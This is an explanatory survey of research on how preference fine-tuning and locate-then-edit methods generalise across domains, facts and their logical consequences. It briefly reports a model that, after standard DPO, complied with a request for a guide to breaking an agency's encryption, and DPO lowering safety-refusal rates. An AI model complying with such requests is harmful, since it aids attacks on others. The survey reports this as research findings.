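DPO's gap on the summaries is about eight times GRPO's, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods over-specialise in the source domain. That conclusion seems too harsh to me.

The two models scored almost the same on the news, 58.1% and 58.8%, but DPO did far better on Reddit. Compared with SFT alone, DPO added 30 points on Reddit and 22 on the news, so nearly three quarters of the improvement carried over. PPO's Reddit score fell below that of the untrained model, so its negative gap isn't a sign of good generalisation either. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the drop partly to forgetting.

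The gap also depends on how good the reference answers are in each domain, and Llama had a 29-point gap before any fine-tuning. The pattern differs between models too. In OLMo, DPO on Reddit data alone left a gap of a point or less. The gap reached 30.6 points (91.0% on Reddit and 60.4% on news) only when SFT used news summaries and DPO then used Reddit pairs.

Forum answers showed almost no gap between domains with any method, but the judge may have overlooked answers in the wrong style. When one cook asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey flavour the meat, a model trained on the engineering forum wrote mostly about dripping fat, smoke and the risk of an oven fire. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the evaluation with instructions to penalise answers in the wrong style for a cooking forum. The win rate of the DPO model trained only on engineering fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, so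 some of the apparent transfer came from lenient judging.

On safety, they conclude that training a model to refuse cybercrime requests does not transfer to violent ones. Their GRPO result suggests instead that Llama learned little from the training but that what it learned did transfer, since its score rose by 5.5 points on cybercrime and 6.6 on violence. With KTO, OLMo learned much more from the cybercrime examples, and its score on violence rose by 28 points without any training on violent prompts.

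### Why the data often mattered more than the objective

A developer moving to a new domain often has prompts from it but no human preference data. Pseudo-labelling creates a substitute by having a larger teacher model answer each prompt. Karouzos and colleagues marked the teacher's answer as preferred and the dataset's original answer as dispreferred, then trained on these pairs in the usual way.

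When Llama was trained on Reddit data alone, its win rate on news was between 58% and 60% with DPO, PPO and GRPO. With pseudo-labelled news data, it was between 78.5% and 83.4% with SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO. Changing the data therefore raised the win rate by about 20 points, while switching among DPO, PPO and GRPO on the Reddit data changed it by less than two. SFT on the teacher's answers scored highest, so learning from the rejected answers brought no further benefit.

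The teacher's data might have helped only because the teacher wrote better answers than people did. To check this, Karouzos and colleagues also had it summarise the Reddit posts. Training on those summaries with DPO raised the news win rate from 58.1% to 62.9%, whereas training on the teacher's news summaries raised it to 78.5%, so most of the benefit came from using data from the target domain. A tenth of the pseudo-labelled news examples was enough for SFT to score 83.7% and DPO 77.1%.

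This fits DPO's tendency to reinforce any feature associated with the chosen answers, since some of those features in Reddit pairs are useful only on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that online methods suffer less because the model's own answers change as it learns, so training doesn't keep rewarding the same features. They did not test this explanation separately.

The high scores also reflect how closely the training resembled the test. The judge, GPT-5-nano, compared each news summary with a human-written reference, and pseudo-labelling had trained the model to prefer the teacher's summaries to that kind of reference. The scores show that the model learned to write like its teacher and that GPT-5-nano rates the result highly, but it is less certain that people would rate it as highly. The researchers checked the judge against people only on forum answers, where it agreed with them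 62–80% of the time, compared with 69–77% agreement between people.

The order of training also made a surprisingly large difference. SFT on news followed by SFT on Reddit gave a news win rate of 56.4%, but the reverse order gave 35.2%. SFT on news followed directly by DPO on Reddit gave 56.8%, and adding SFT on Reddit between them raised this to 65.6%. Researchers who compare objectives under a single training recipe could easily mistake an effect of the recipe for an effect of the objective.

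DPO also did not always preserve what OLMo had learned from pseudo-labelled SFT. After that SFT, OLMo's safety scores were 99.8% on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence. DPO on the pseudo-labelled pairs then lowered them to 74.5% and 63.1%, although KTO and ORPO kept both above 95%. Razin and colleagues saw a similar drop in refusals when DPO made the preferred answers less probable, but Karouzos and colleagues did not measure whether the preferred answers became less probable here.

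### The loss of variety

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity much as Kirk and colleagues had, using 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts. Their score for variety in meaning is zero when all the summaries mean the same thing. Llama scored 0.46 after SFT on Reddit and 0.24 after DPO. Offline training on pseudo-labelled news reduced the score to 0.07 or 0.08, while PPO and GRPO on the same kind of data kept it at 0.22 and 0.25.

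The pseudo-labelled model had learned the teacher's stock phrasing. Its summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football all opened with "The article discusses" and went on to say what the author describes or recommends. This template appeared in about 10% of the model's summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's, but in only about 0.2% of those written by people. A win rate can't measure this repetition, because the judge sees one summary at a time and each is fluent.

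Someone who wants a reliable summary of one article may not mind if it follows a template, and Karouzos and colleagues recommend pseudo-labelling for such tasks. For open-ended writing, they suggest SFT on a mixture of source and target data, which gave Llama a news win rate of 57.3% and a variety score of 0.31.

### Transfer across languages

Some preferences carry over to other languages, a much bigger change than moving from one forum to another. Li, Yong and Bach, in *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), used DPO with only English preference pairs to make multilingual models less toxic. In mGPT-1.3B, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages.

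They traced this to parts of the network that different languages share. The toxic value vectors that Lee and colleagues found in GPT2-medium have counterparts in multilingual models, which both activate on prompts and promote toxic words in several languages. Training that keeps these vectors inactive in English therefore keeps them inactive in other languages. Transfer was also stronger for languages whose sentences the model represented more like their English translations.

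This suggests that preference fine-tuning carries over better when the model handles both domains with the same internal features. A toxic sentence may activate much the same features in French as in English, even though the two languages look very different. Reddit and news summaries share a task and a language, but some of what makes a summary good is specific to each domain.

### What the theory guarantees

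Recent theory makes the idea of shared features precise. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, describe each answer to a prompt by a list of numbers, its features, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. They then split the features of any answer into two parts:

features = part covered by the training prompts + remainder

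Answers to the training prompts vary along the directions in the covered part, so training provides information about how those directions affect the reward, but none about the remainder. In the invented medicine example, answers about painkillers may differ in whether they warn about the dose, but none mentions dependence. Training on them therefore can't teach a model how much a warning about dependence is worth, which could matter a lot with sleeping pills.

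The feature coverage assumption is that the remainder is small for every possible prompt and answer, and shrinks at least as fast as 1/n as the number of training prompts, n, grows. Under this assumption, Li and colleagues prove that the trained model falls short of the best possible one by at most an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Using four times as many prompts therefore roughly halves this bound, regardless of the number of features.

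That result applies to a fully converged model. In the analysis, ordinary stochastic training, which uses one prompt at a time, needs about n⁴ steps to match it for n prompts, or a trillion steps for 1,000 prompts. This bound is a worst case, so real training may need far fewer steps, but it gives developers little practical guidance.

The proof also assumes access to the true rewards, whereas real RLHF estimates them from preferences. The simulations used 24 and 32 dimensions, while a language model's internal states have thousands. Most importantly, the guarantee applies to new prompts from the same population as the training prompts, and it extends to a new domain only if the coverage assumption already includes that domain. Li and colleagues warn that relying on the bounds in safety-critical uses could lead developers to underestimate errors.

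Real preference data also contains mistakes. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. Im and Li analyse DPO and two related objectives when each label has probability ε of being reversed. If the prompts that call for different answers form tight, well-separated clusters in the model's internal representation, the trained model ranks almost every new pair correctly even when ε is fairly close to one half.

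When the clusters are less distinct, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of wrong labels. Going from 10% to 40% wrong labels therefore multiplies the number needed by at least 16. At 50%, the labels carry no information, so the model can only guess.

Im and Li checked this on Llama-3.1-8B with sets of statements that a model might agree or disagree with. They flipped some of the labels and tested on the held-out tenth of each set. Accuracy stayed high with more flipped labels for a behaviour whose two kinds of statement were far apart in the model's representation than for one where they were closer together. An instruction-tuned version of Llama, which separated the statements more clearly, was also more robust to flipped labels.

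The proof covers single-token answers and a limited number of training steps, and it assumes labelling errors are random. Real raters also make systematic errors, such as favouring longer answers, which more data would reinforce. The test statements came from the same sets as the training statements, so robustness to wrong labels is not evidence of robustness to a new domain.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) addresses cases where the prompts or preferences in use differ from those in the training data. Standard DPO assumes they will be the same. TPO instead trains the model for the worst case within limits the developer sets. There are separate limits for how much the mix of user groups, the prompts within each group, and the preferences between the same two answers can change.

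The guarantee is that the weights learned from a finite dataset approach those that unlimited data would give. The error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples in the smallest group, so halving the error takes 16 times as many examples in that group. The proof also requires a coverage assumption and a simplified model whose answer probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features.

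A developer using TPO still has to decide in advance how large a shift to prepare for, and a new domain may fall outside that range. Jian and Yang also leave the distribution of candidate answers unchanged, because an offline dataset contains a fixed set of answers. Their method therefore does not explicitly account for a shift in responses, and Lin and colleagues found DPO's implicit reward less accurate under such a shift.

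## Does preference training for accuracy correct what a model knows?

Preference training for accuracy mostly changes how a model uses facts it already holds. It can also add a new fact, but the evidence for that comes from methods that edit one short answer at a time, and those edits often don't change the model's answers to related questions.

Suppose a model writes that the cellist Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist, and stops doing so after being trained to prefer accurate biographies to inaccurate ones. It may have learned his instrument from the training. It may have already stored "cellist" and now produce it more reliably. Or it may have learned to avoid details it is unsure of, and call him "a celebrated musician". All three changes remove the error, but the third doesn't help someone who asks which instrument he plays.

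Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, separate storing a fact from retrieving it with a product:

P(correct answer) = P(fact is stored) × P(model gives the fact when asked, if stored)

If a model stores 80% of the facts in a test and gives 70% of those when asked, it scores 56%. Training it to give 90% of the facts it stores raises the score to 72% without teaching it any new ones.

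### How researchers make factual preference pairs

Checking facts by hand is slow, so Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) automated it in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They had Llama-1-7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 then split the biographies into atomic claims, which each state one fact. In one version of the method, a small fact-checking model judged whether Wikipedia supported each claim, and a biography's score was the share of its claims that were supported.

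The other version used no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. In both versions, the biography with the higher average score in each pair became the chosen answer. Ten biographies per person give 45 pairs each, or up to 13,320 pairs in total before removing ties. *FLAME* (2024) applied the Wikipedia-based method to 4,950 biographies.

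Tian and colleagues trained a 7B model with DPO and tested it on biographies of 59 people not used in training. They repeated the experiment with questions about common medical conditions. Compared with Llama-2-chat, which was trained with ordinary RLHF, their model had a 58% lower rate of factual errors in biographies and a 40% lower rate in medical answers. When trained on the Wikipedia-based preference pairs, the model made more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones than after SFT, so the improvement did not come only from saying less. The version trained without a reference text narrowly failed to improve on both counts.

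The training contained no biographies of the people in the test, so it probably didn't teach the model new facts about them. More likely, the model got better at retrieving facts it already knew. But the test still asked for biographies, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to other kinds of question.

Another problem is that each label covers a whole biography. The rejected biography usually contains many correct claims, and DPO makes them less likely along with the errors. *Mask-DPO* (2025) has a model check every sentence, then trains only on the correct content in the chosen answer and the incorrect content in the rejected one.

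### Biography training on other questions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, tested whether factuality training works outside its own domain. They built about 2,750 pairs of biographies for each of two models, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and trained on them with DPO and four related algorithms. They then tested each model on new biographies and three other datasets:

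- FAVA asks for open-ended explanations on many topics.
- FPQA asks questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (his was the 1921 prize).
- KUQA asks short questions about particular people and things.

The first two scores in the table are the percentage of claims that the reference source supported, and the other two measure accuracy. The "atomic pairs" are part of the remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose.

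| Model | Training | Biographies | FAVA | FPQA | KUQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | None | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
| | DPO | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 |
| | DPO with atomic pairs | 88.1 | 63.7 | 39.0 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA-3 | None | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| | DPO | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 |
| | DPO with atomic pairs | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 |

With DPO, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 both improved on biographies and slightly on FAVA, the test most like writing a biography. Accuracy on KUQA, which tests direct questions, fell in all ten combinations of model and algorithm, even when biographies became more accurate. On prompts with false premises, LLaMA-2 improved but LLaMA-3 lost 27 points under DPO.

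Yuan and colleagues report a largest drop of 8.47 points, but this is an average over all four tests, including the biographies. In the same run, LLaMA-3's accuracy on false premises fell from 82.9% to 47.3%.

They consider two explanations. The training may have barely changed the model's behaviour outside biographies (under-alignment), or it may have taught the model irrelevant features of the biographies (over-alignment). For each token the trained LLaMA-2 wrote, they checked whether the original model would have ranked it differently at the same point. Differences in ranking were about three times as common in biographies as in FAVA answers, so they conclude that under-alignment is the main cause.

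That fits the FAVA results, where scores hardly moved. It doesn't explain LLaMA-3's 27-point drop on false premises, where the model's behaviour clearly changed. Yuan and colleagues report token shifts only for biographies and FAVA. Training on biographies never rewards a model for challenging the prompt, which may partly explain the drop, but they didn't test this.

Their remedy adds preference pairs about single facts. They split the biographies into atomic claims and asked the model repeatedly whether each claim was true. They kept the claims it sometimes judged correctly and sometimes incorrectly, using a correct verdict as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. Because this excludes claims the model never judges correctly, the method is meant to improve retrieval of facts the model already stores, not to add new ones.

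Adding 2,063 of these pairs raised LLaMA-3's scores on false premises and short questions, but made its open-ended answers less accurate under all five algorithms. With DPO, its average over the four tests was still two points below the original model's, although three of the other algorithms brought the average above the original's. Adding more biography pairs sharply lowered accuracy on KUQA.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

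The obvious way to add facts to a model is to include them in the fine-tuning examples. Researchers had long suspected that this teaches the model to hallucinate, or state falsehoods fluently, because it learns to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023.

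To measure what the model knew, they first asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time recording its most probable answer and 16 random samples. A fact was "highly known" if the most probable answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, and "weakly known" if only some of the random samples were right. If no answer was right, the fact was "unknown". About 36% of the facts in their dataset were unknown.

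They then used SFT on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. After five to ten passes through the data, when its accuracy on separate questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it answered other questions less accurately. A simple formula described the relationship well:

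accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning only the known half gives an accuracy of about 40.6%, and then learning the unknown half reduces it to 36.4%. For seven types of question absent from training, the coefficients of K and U were 3.2 and −3.0, so learning unknown examples also reduced accuracy on other subjects, but by less.

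A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly when training stopped early, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Training on maybe known facts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts. Yuan and colleagues similarly selected claims that the model judged inconsistently.

Gekhman and colleagues studied SFT and left DPO to future work, so their result is only indirect evidence about preference training. Later papers treat the effect as established and look for causes and remedies. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) formulates a "forgetting law". *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) breaks the effect down by knowledge type and task, and reduces it by adding a small number of known facts late in training.

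### Editing a fact with DPO

Preference training can store a new fact if the chosen answer contains it. In *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*, Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2024) use a method they call KDPO, which makes the new answer the chosen one and the model's current answer the rejected one.

In an example from the KDPO paper, the prompt is "Lionel Messi was born in the city of", the model's answer is "Rosario, Argentina" and the edit is "Milan, Italy". Ordinary DPO would reduce the probability of "Argentina" after "Rosario", which might weaken the model's knowledge of where Rosario is. KDPO instead has the model predict each word of the rejected answer after the preceding words of the new one. The first prediction is still "Rosario", but after "Messi was born in the city of Milan", the model is likely to predict "Italy", which is also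 the next word of the new answer. The terms for "Italy" then cancel in the loss, and training changes only the choice between Rosario and Milan.

The method repeats this prediction every eight training steps and stops once the model gives the new answer, which takes 29 steps on average. It changes only one layer. After 100 edits in a row to LLaMA-3-8B, the model gave the new answer to the edited questions and their paraphrases 90.2% of the time. The best competing method, fine-tuning a single layer on the new answers, reached 87.7%. Its locality score was 10.6%, compared with 41.7% for KDPO. Plain DPO did about as well as KDPO after 100 edits, but after 500 it had fewer successful edits and damaged general abilities more.

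Some of these edits were counterfactual, so the model can't have known the answers beforehand, and learning them is evidence of storage. But the average portability score, which covers aliases, reversed relations and questions one step removed from the edit, was only between 35% and 52% across the models and numbers of edits. An edit can also count as successful when the fact makes no sense. One test item in the paper asks for the ecological status of the Bali myna, a bird, and the answer to be learned is "myna".

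### When the preferred answer is false

Training on ordinary preference data can make a model less accurate, because people may prefer a confident error. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of a rater who prefers a polished answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital to a plain "Canberra". Five of the seven models they tested hallucinated more often after standard DPO on general preference data.

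Their method, F-DPO, has GPT-4o-mini label every answer as factual or hallucinated. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It also changes the loss for pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer:

loss = −log σ(margin − βλ)

λ is a penalty, which they set to 100. If β were 0.1, for example, such a pair would keep a strong influence on training until its margin reached about 10. At a margin of 5, a pair contributes less than 1% of the maximum update in standard DPO, but more than 99% with the penalty.

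Chaduvula and colleagues trained models on 45,000 preference pairs, including some in which a language model had deliberately inserted errors into a correct answer. On held-out prompts from the same data, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate was 42.4% before this training, 30.2% after standard DPO and 8.4% after F-DPO. F-DPO beat standard DPO on all seven models and beat the original model on six of them.

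The results on other data are much less impressive. On AlpacaEval, the original Qwen3-8B hallucinated in only 1.7% of answers, and F-DPO raised this to 3.0%. The changes in the other models were mostly small. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at picking the one true answer from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%. This is better evidence of transfer, but it was reported for only one model.

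Part of the improvement may also come from a change in how the model answers. GPT-4o-mini labelled the training data under instructions to count vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as hallucinated, and it also scored the final results. In one published example, the standard DPO model goes along with a request for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption and receives 1 out of 10 for factuality, while the F-DPO model declines and receives 9. This difference reflects willingness to help with something harmful and has little to do with what either model knows. However, Chaduvula and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated well with human scores (r = 0.8) on a sample of answers.

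### When the rejected answer is true

F-DPO corrects preference pairs in which the chosen answer is false. Yamamoto and Kawahara address pairs in which both answers are true. Such pairs are common when a developer uses the model's own answers as the rejected ones.

Training starts with synthetic text about the new facts, which is meant to store them in the model. The model then answers questions about those facts, and each preference pair has a reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. If the first stage has worked, most of the rejected answers are already correct. On AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time, 85.2% of them were.

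One AToKE case concerns the footballer Brian Kidd, who moved from Manchester United to Arsenal in 1974. If the preferred response is the reference answer, "Arsenal F.C.", and the rejected response is the model's own answer, "He was a player of Arsenal F.C. from 1974 to 1976", both name the right club. DPO can then only train the model to favour the shorter wording, and it makes a correct statement less likely.

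The new method, SD-DPO, has another model, gpt-5-mini, judge whether each rejected answer agrees with the reference on the facts. If it doesn't, training proceeds as usual. If it does, the method reverses the pair, so that the model's own wording becomes the preferred one, and gives the pair a smaller weight:

w = p / (1 − p)

The share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer is p. On AToKE p is 0.148, so w, the weight on the other pairs, is about 0.17. Out of 1,000 pairs, 148 push the model towards the style of the reference answers with full weight, and the other 852 push it away from that style with a weight of 0.17 each, or 148 in total. These cancel, which leaves the factual difference in the 148 pairs with a wrong answer.

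Discarding the 852 pairs would not achieve this, because the model would still learn the reference style from the remaining pairs. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair. Real answers vary in length, so that difference is only roughly constant.

In early runs, reversing pairs left the model unable to end its answers, because it made the reference answers less likely and these all stop in the same way. Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore exclude the end marker from the loss, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

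| Llama-3.1-8B on AToKE | Recent fact | Old fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.025 | 0.147 | 0.086 |
| After training on synthetic text | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.885 |
| Then standard DPO | 0.620 | 0.855 | 0.738 |
| Then SD-DPO | 0.987 | 0.976 | 0.982 |

Most of the improvement came from training on the text, and SD-DPO added about ten points. Standard DPO on the same pairs caused a loss of about 15 points. The loss was larger for Qwen3-8B, for which 87% of the rejected answers were correct, and only one point for Gemma4-E2B, for which 27% were. This supports the explanation that DPO does harm by making correct answers less likely.

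### What a score of 0.982 on AToKE measures

The score shows that the model can give whichever of two stored facts is correct for the period asked about. This is useful because an edit that overwrote the old fact would leave a model unable to answer questions about where Kidd played in 1970.

The test score is not evidence of conceptual use, because all the questions were benchmark-style queries and none required the model to work anything out from the facts, such as whether Kidd could have been a team-mate of someone who joined Arsenal in 1975. For each case, the training text included 44 questions with answers, spread evenly over the four types of question in the test (the old or the new fact, with or without dates). The test questions came from the same templates, and 3.5% of them were identical to training questions, although removing those barely changed the score.

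The judge also accepted any answer that contained the expected fact and didn't contradict it, whatever the answer's form. About 18% of the SD-DPO model's answers were longer than 1,000 words, mostly because they repeated one or two sentences, and the judge still marked nearly 99% of these as correct. The AToKE results come from a single training run per model, and nobody checked the judge's decisions against human ones.

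Yamamoto and Kawahara's other test, QuALITY, is closer to conceptual queries. Its multiple-choice questions concern long texts, many of them stories, and often ask about motives and causes. The model was trained on synthetic text about these texts and had to answer from memory. SD-DPO raised accuracy from 56.2% to 58.6%, the average of the best points from three runs. In the best-documented run, the model usually recalled parts of the story before choosing an answer. It correctly answered 443 questions that the models without SD-DPO got wrong, but missed 303 that they got right. When it was wrong, it typically told a coherent but false version of the story as confidently as when it was right.

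## What does editing one fact change, and do its consequences follow?

Editing a single fact usually changes the model's answer to the edited question, and it can also disturb facts about similar subjects. But the model often answers incorrectly about facts that logically follow from the edit. On the standard test, the best-known editing methods get only about a fifth of these implied facts right, unless the researcher works them out and edits them too.

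In preference training and ordinary fine-tuning, the training process determines which weights change. Locate-then-edit methods calculate the change with a formula, so we can work out from it which other facts the edit will change.

### Keys, values and ROME's formula

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which processes one token at a time in two steps. The first step turns the model's internal state into a long list of activations, 14,336 numbers in Llama-3-8B. The second step multiplies that list by a matrix, W, and the layer adds the result to the internal state. Locate-then-edit methods call the list of activations a key, k, and the result a value, v:

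Wk = v

Lee and colleagues also used "key" and "value" in their work on toxicity, but for the vectors of a single neuron. Here, a key is the pattern of activation across all the neurons in the block.

According to *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025), these methods assume that the key encodes the subject of a fact and the value encodes the relation and the answer. Suppose a developer wants a model to continue "Chrome was developed by" with "Apple" instead of "Google". The method puts "Chrome" after several opening phrases, records the activations at its last token ("rome") and averages them to get the key. To find the new value, it adds a vector to the internal state at that token and adjusts the vector by gradient descent to make "Apple" more probable. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model continues "Chrome is a". The method then needs a new matrix that turns the key into the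 new value.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, short for rank-one model editing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME edits one layer. It requires the new matrix W′ to give exactly the new value v\* for the edited key k\*, and among all such matrices it picks the one that changes the values of other keys least, measured by squared error. The solution is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

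C is the key covariance, the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of ordinary text, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The update is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a matrix of rank one. For any key, it can therefore only add some multiple of a single vector, v\* − Wk\*. The multiple for a key k is

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

This is 1 for the edited key. C⁻¹ shrinks it along directions common in ordinary text, so the edit disturbs fewer everyday keys.

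### A worked example with three keys

Suppose keys and values had two numbers each, and W and C were both the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Let Chrome's key be (1, 0), Firefox's (0.6, 0.8) and Apple's (0, 1). The edit should make Chrome's key give the value (0, 1), which stands for "developed by Apple". Keys and values belong to separate spaces, so it doesn't matter that Apple's key has the same numbers as this value.

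The difference v\* − Wk\* is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to the identity gives the new W, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before | Value after | Multiple of (−1, 1) added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Firefox (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | 0.6 |
| Apple (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

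The edit to Chrome also changes Firefox's value, which should have stayed the same. The change is 60% as large as Chrome's because the two keys have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Apple's key is orthogonal to Chrome's, so Apple's value does not change. If the model answers "Which browsers has Apple developed?" from what it stores under Apple, it will still leave out Chrome, even though the edit implies that Apple developed it.

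In this picture, the similarity between keys determines which stored facts change, regardless of how the facts are logically related. But a model can also derive a consequence as it answers. Suppose an edit makes Apple the developer of Chrome. When asked where Chrome's developer has its headquarters, the model might get "Apple" from the edited layer and the location from later layers, with no change to anything stored under Apple. Edits should therefore carry over less reliably to consequences that the model stores as separate facts than to those it works out from the edited fact.

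### Many edits at once, and protected keys

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023) extended ROME to large batches in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the paper that introduced MEMIT. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. In each layer it collects the edited keys as the columns of a matrix K and the wanted changes in value as the columns of a matrix R, then adds this to W:

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

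C₀ is the key covariance multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to preserve existing values. ROME guarantees that the edited key produces the new value, while MEMIT produces a value between the old and the new. If C₀ were the identity in the example, MEMIT would move Chrome's value only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). The formula also works poorly for two facts about the same subject, because they have nearly the same key and no matrix can turn one key into two different values.

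AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds a projection, P, that protects chosen keys. P removes from any vector the part that lies along the protected directions:

Δ = RKᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, so that a new edit disturbs those edits less. The identity matrix I keeps the update small. Multiplying a protected key by P gives zero, so the update does not change that key's value.

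In the two-dimensional example, protecting one key moves the disturbance to another. If P protects Firefox's key, and we leave out I so that the edit succeeds completely, the new W has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). Chrome gives (0, 1) as intended and Firefox still gives (0.6, 0.8), but Apple gives (0.75, 0.25) instead of (0, 1). A real key has thousands of numbers, which leaves far more room for the edit, but the keys from ordinary text also spread over many directions. AlphaEdit therefore uses a threshold to pick out the directions that ordinary keys use too little to need protection, and confines the edit to those.

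Protection also requires a larger update. Huang and colleagues prove that if an edit leaves another key's value exactly as it was, then

size of the change in value ≤ B × ‖k\*‖ × √(1 − d²)

where B is the size of the update, ‖k\*‖ is the length of the edited key and d is the cosine similarity between the two keys. Compared with an unprotected edit, the update must be at least 1/√(1 − d²) times as large. That is 1.25 times for Firefox, where d is 0.6, and about 7 times if d is 0.99. A larger update has more capacity to disturb keys that nobody thought to protect.

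### Do similar keys suffer in real models?

Park and colleagues collected the keys of 10,000 entities and separated the directions that most keys share from those that distinguish one entity from another. They then edited Llama-3-8B with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit and gave it prompts about neighbouring subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same. On these prompts, the shared directions accounted for 68% of the update's effect with MEMIT and 81% with AlphaEdit, measured by squared size. On the edited prompts, they accounted for 28% and 46%. Much of the spillover between subjects therefore comes from what their keys have in common, such as the features of a proper name.

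The paper's method, SUIT, removes the shared part from the key before calculating the update. It also limits the new value to two directions, one meant to raise the new answer's probability and one to lower the old answer's. The shared part then accounted for only 2% of the effect on neighbouring prompts. After 1,000 edits in batches of 100, Llama-3-8B still gave 74% of its original answers about neighbouring subjects with SUIT, compared with 31% with AlphaEdit. With either method, the model gave the new answer to more than 97% of the edited questions.

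Huang and colleagues found a similar relationship in GPT-J. With the five editors they tested, the model more often got facts wrong that should have stayed the same when their keys were closer to the edited fact's key. For facts that should have changed, moderate similarity was associated with more correct updates, but very high similarity could be associated with fewer when the new answers differed. Both patterns fit the matrix picture, since it is hard to map very similar keys to different values. Huang and colleagues did not vary similarity experimentally, so other differences between the facts may contribute.

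### Reversed facts and questions with several steps

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described one of the simplest failures in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models then failed to answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

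Apple and Chrome are a smaller example of the same problem, because the reversed fact starts from a different subject and therefore has a different key. Berglund and colleagues found the problem with fine-tuning, which can change any weight, so it isn't specific to locate-then-edit methods.

Later work has narrowed the claim. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found that models generally handled reversals and simple deductions more flexibly when the information was in the prompt than after fine-tuning on it. Fine-tuning could produce correct reversals when the facts were part of a larger structure of knowledge. It also generalised better when the researchers had a model draw inferences from the facts in a prompt and added those inferences to the training data.

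MQuAKE (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests longer chains of consequences. If an edit changes the British prime minister, a two-step question might ask who is married to the prime minister. The editing methods of the time recalled the edited facts well but failed badly on these questions. The paper proposes storing the edits outside the model, which then breaks each question into steps and looks up relevant edits as it goes. This improves the answers but doesn't make the model's weights any more consistent.

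A corrected version, MQuAKE-Remastered, followed in 2025. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) considered using it in *PropMEND* but found that the final answer appeared word for word in the edited facts in every instance they examined. A model could therefore answer correctly by repeating part of the edit, without connecting the steps.

### Six kinds of ripple effect

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) built RippleEdits, the most widely used test of whether an edit's consequences follow, from about 5,000 edits. Its six criteria cover four kinds of answer that should change after an edit and two that should stay the same. In their tests, none of the editing methods available at the time changed related facts consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

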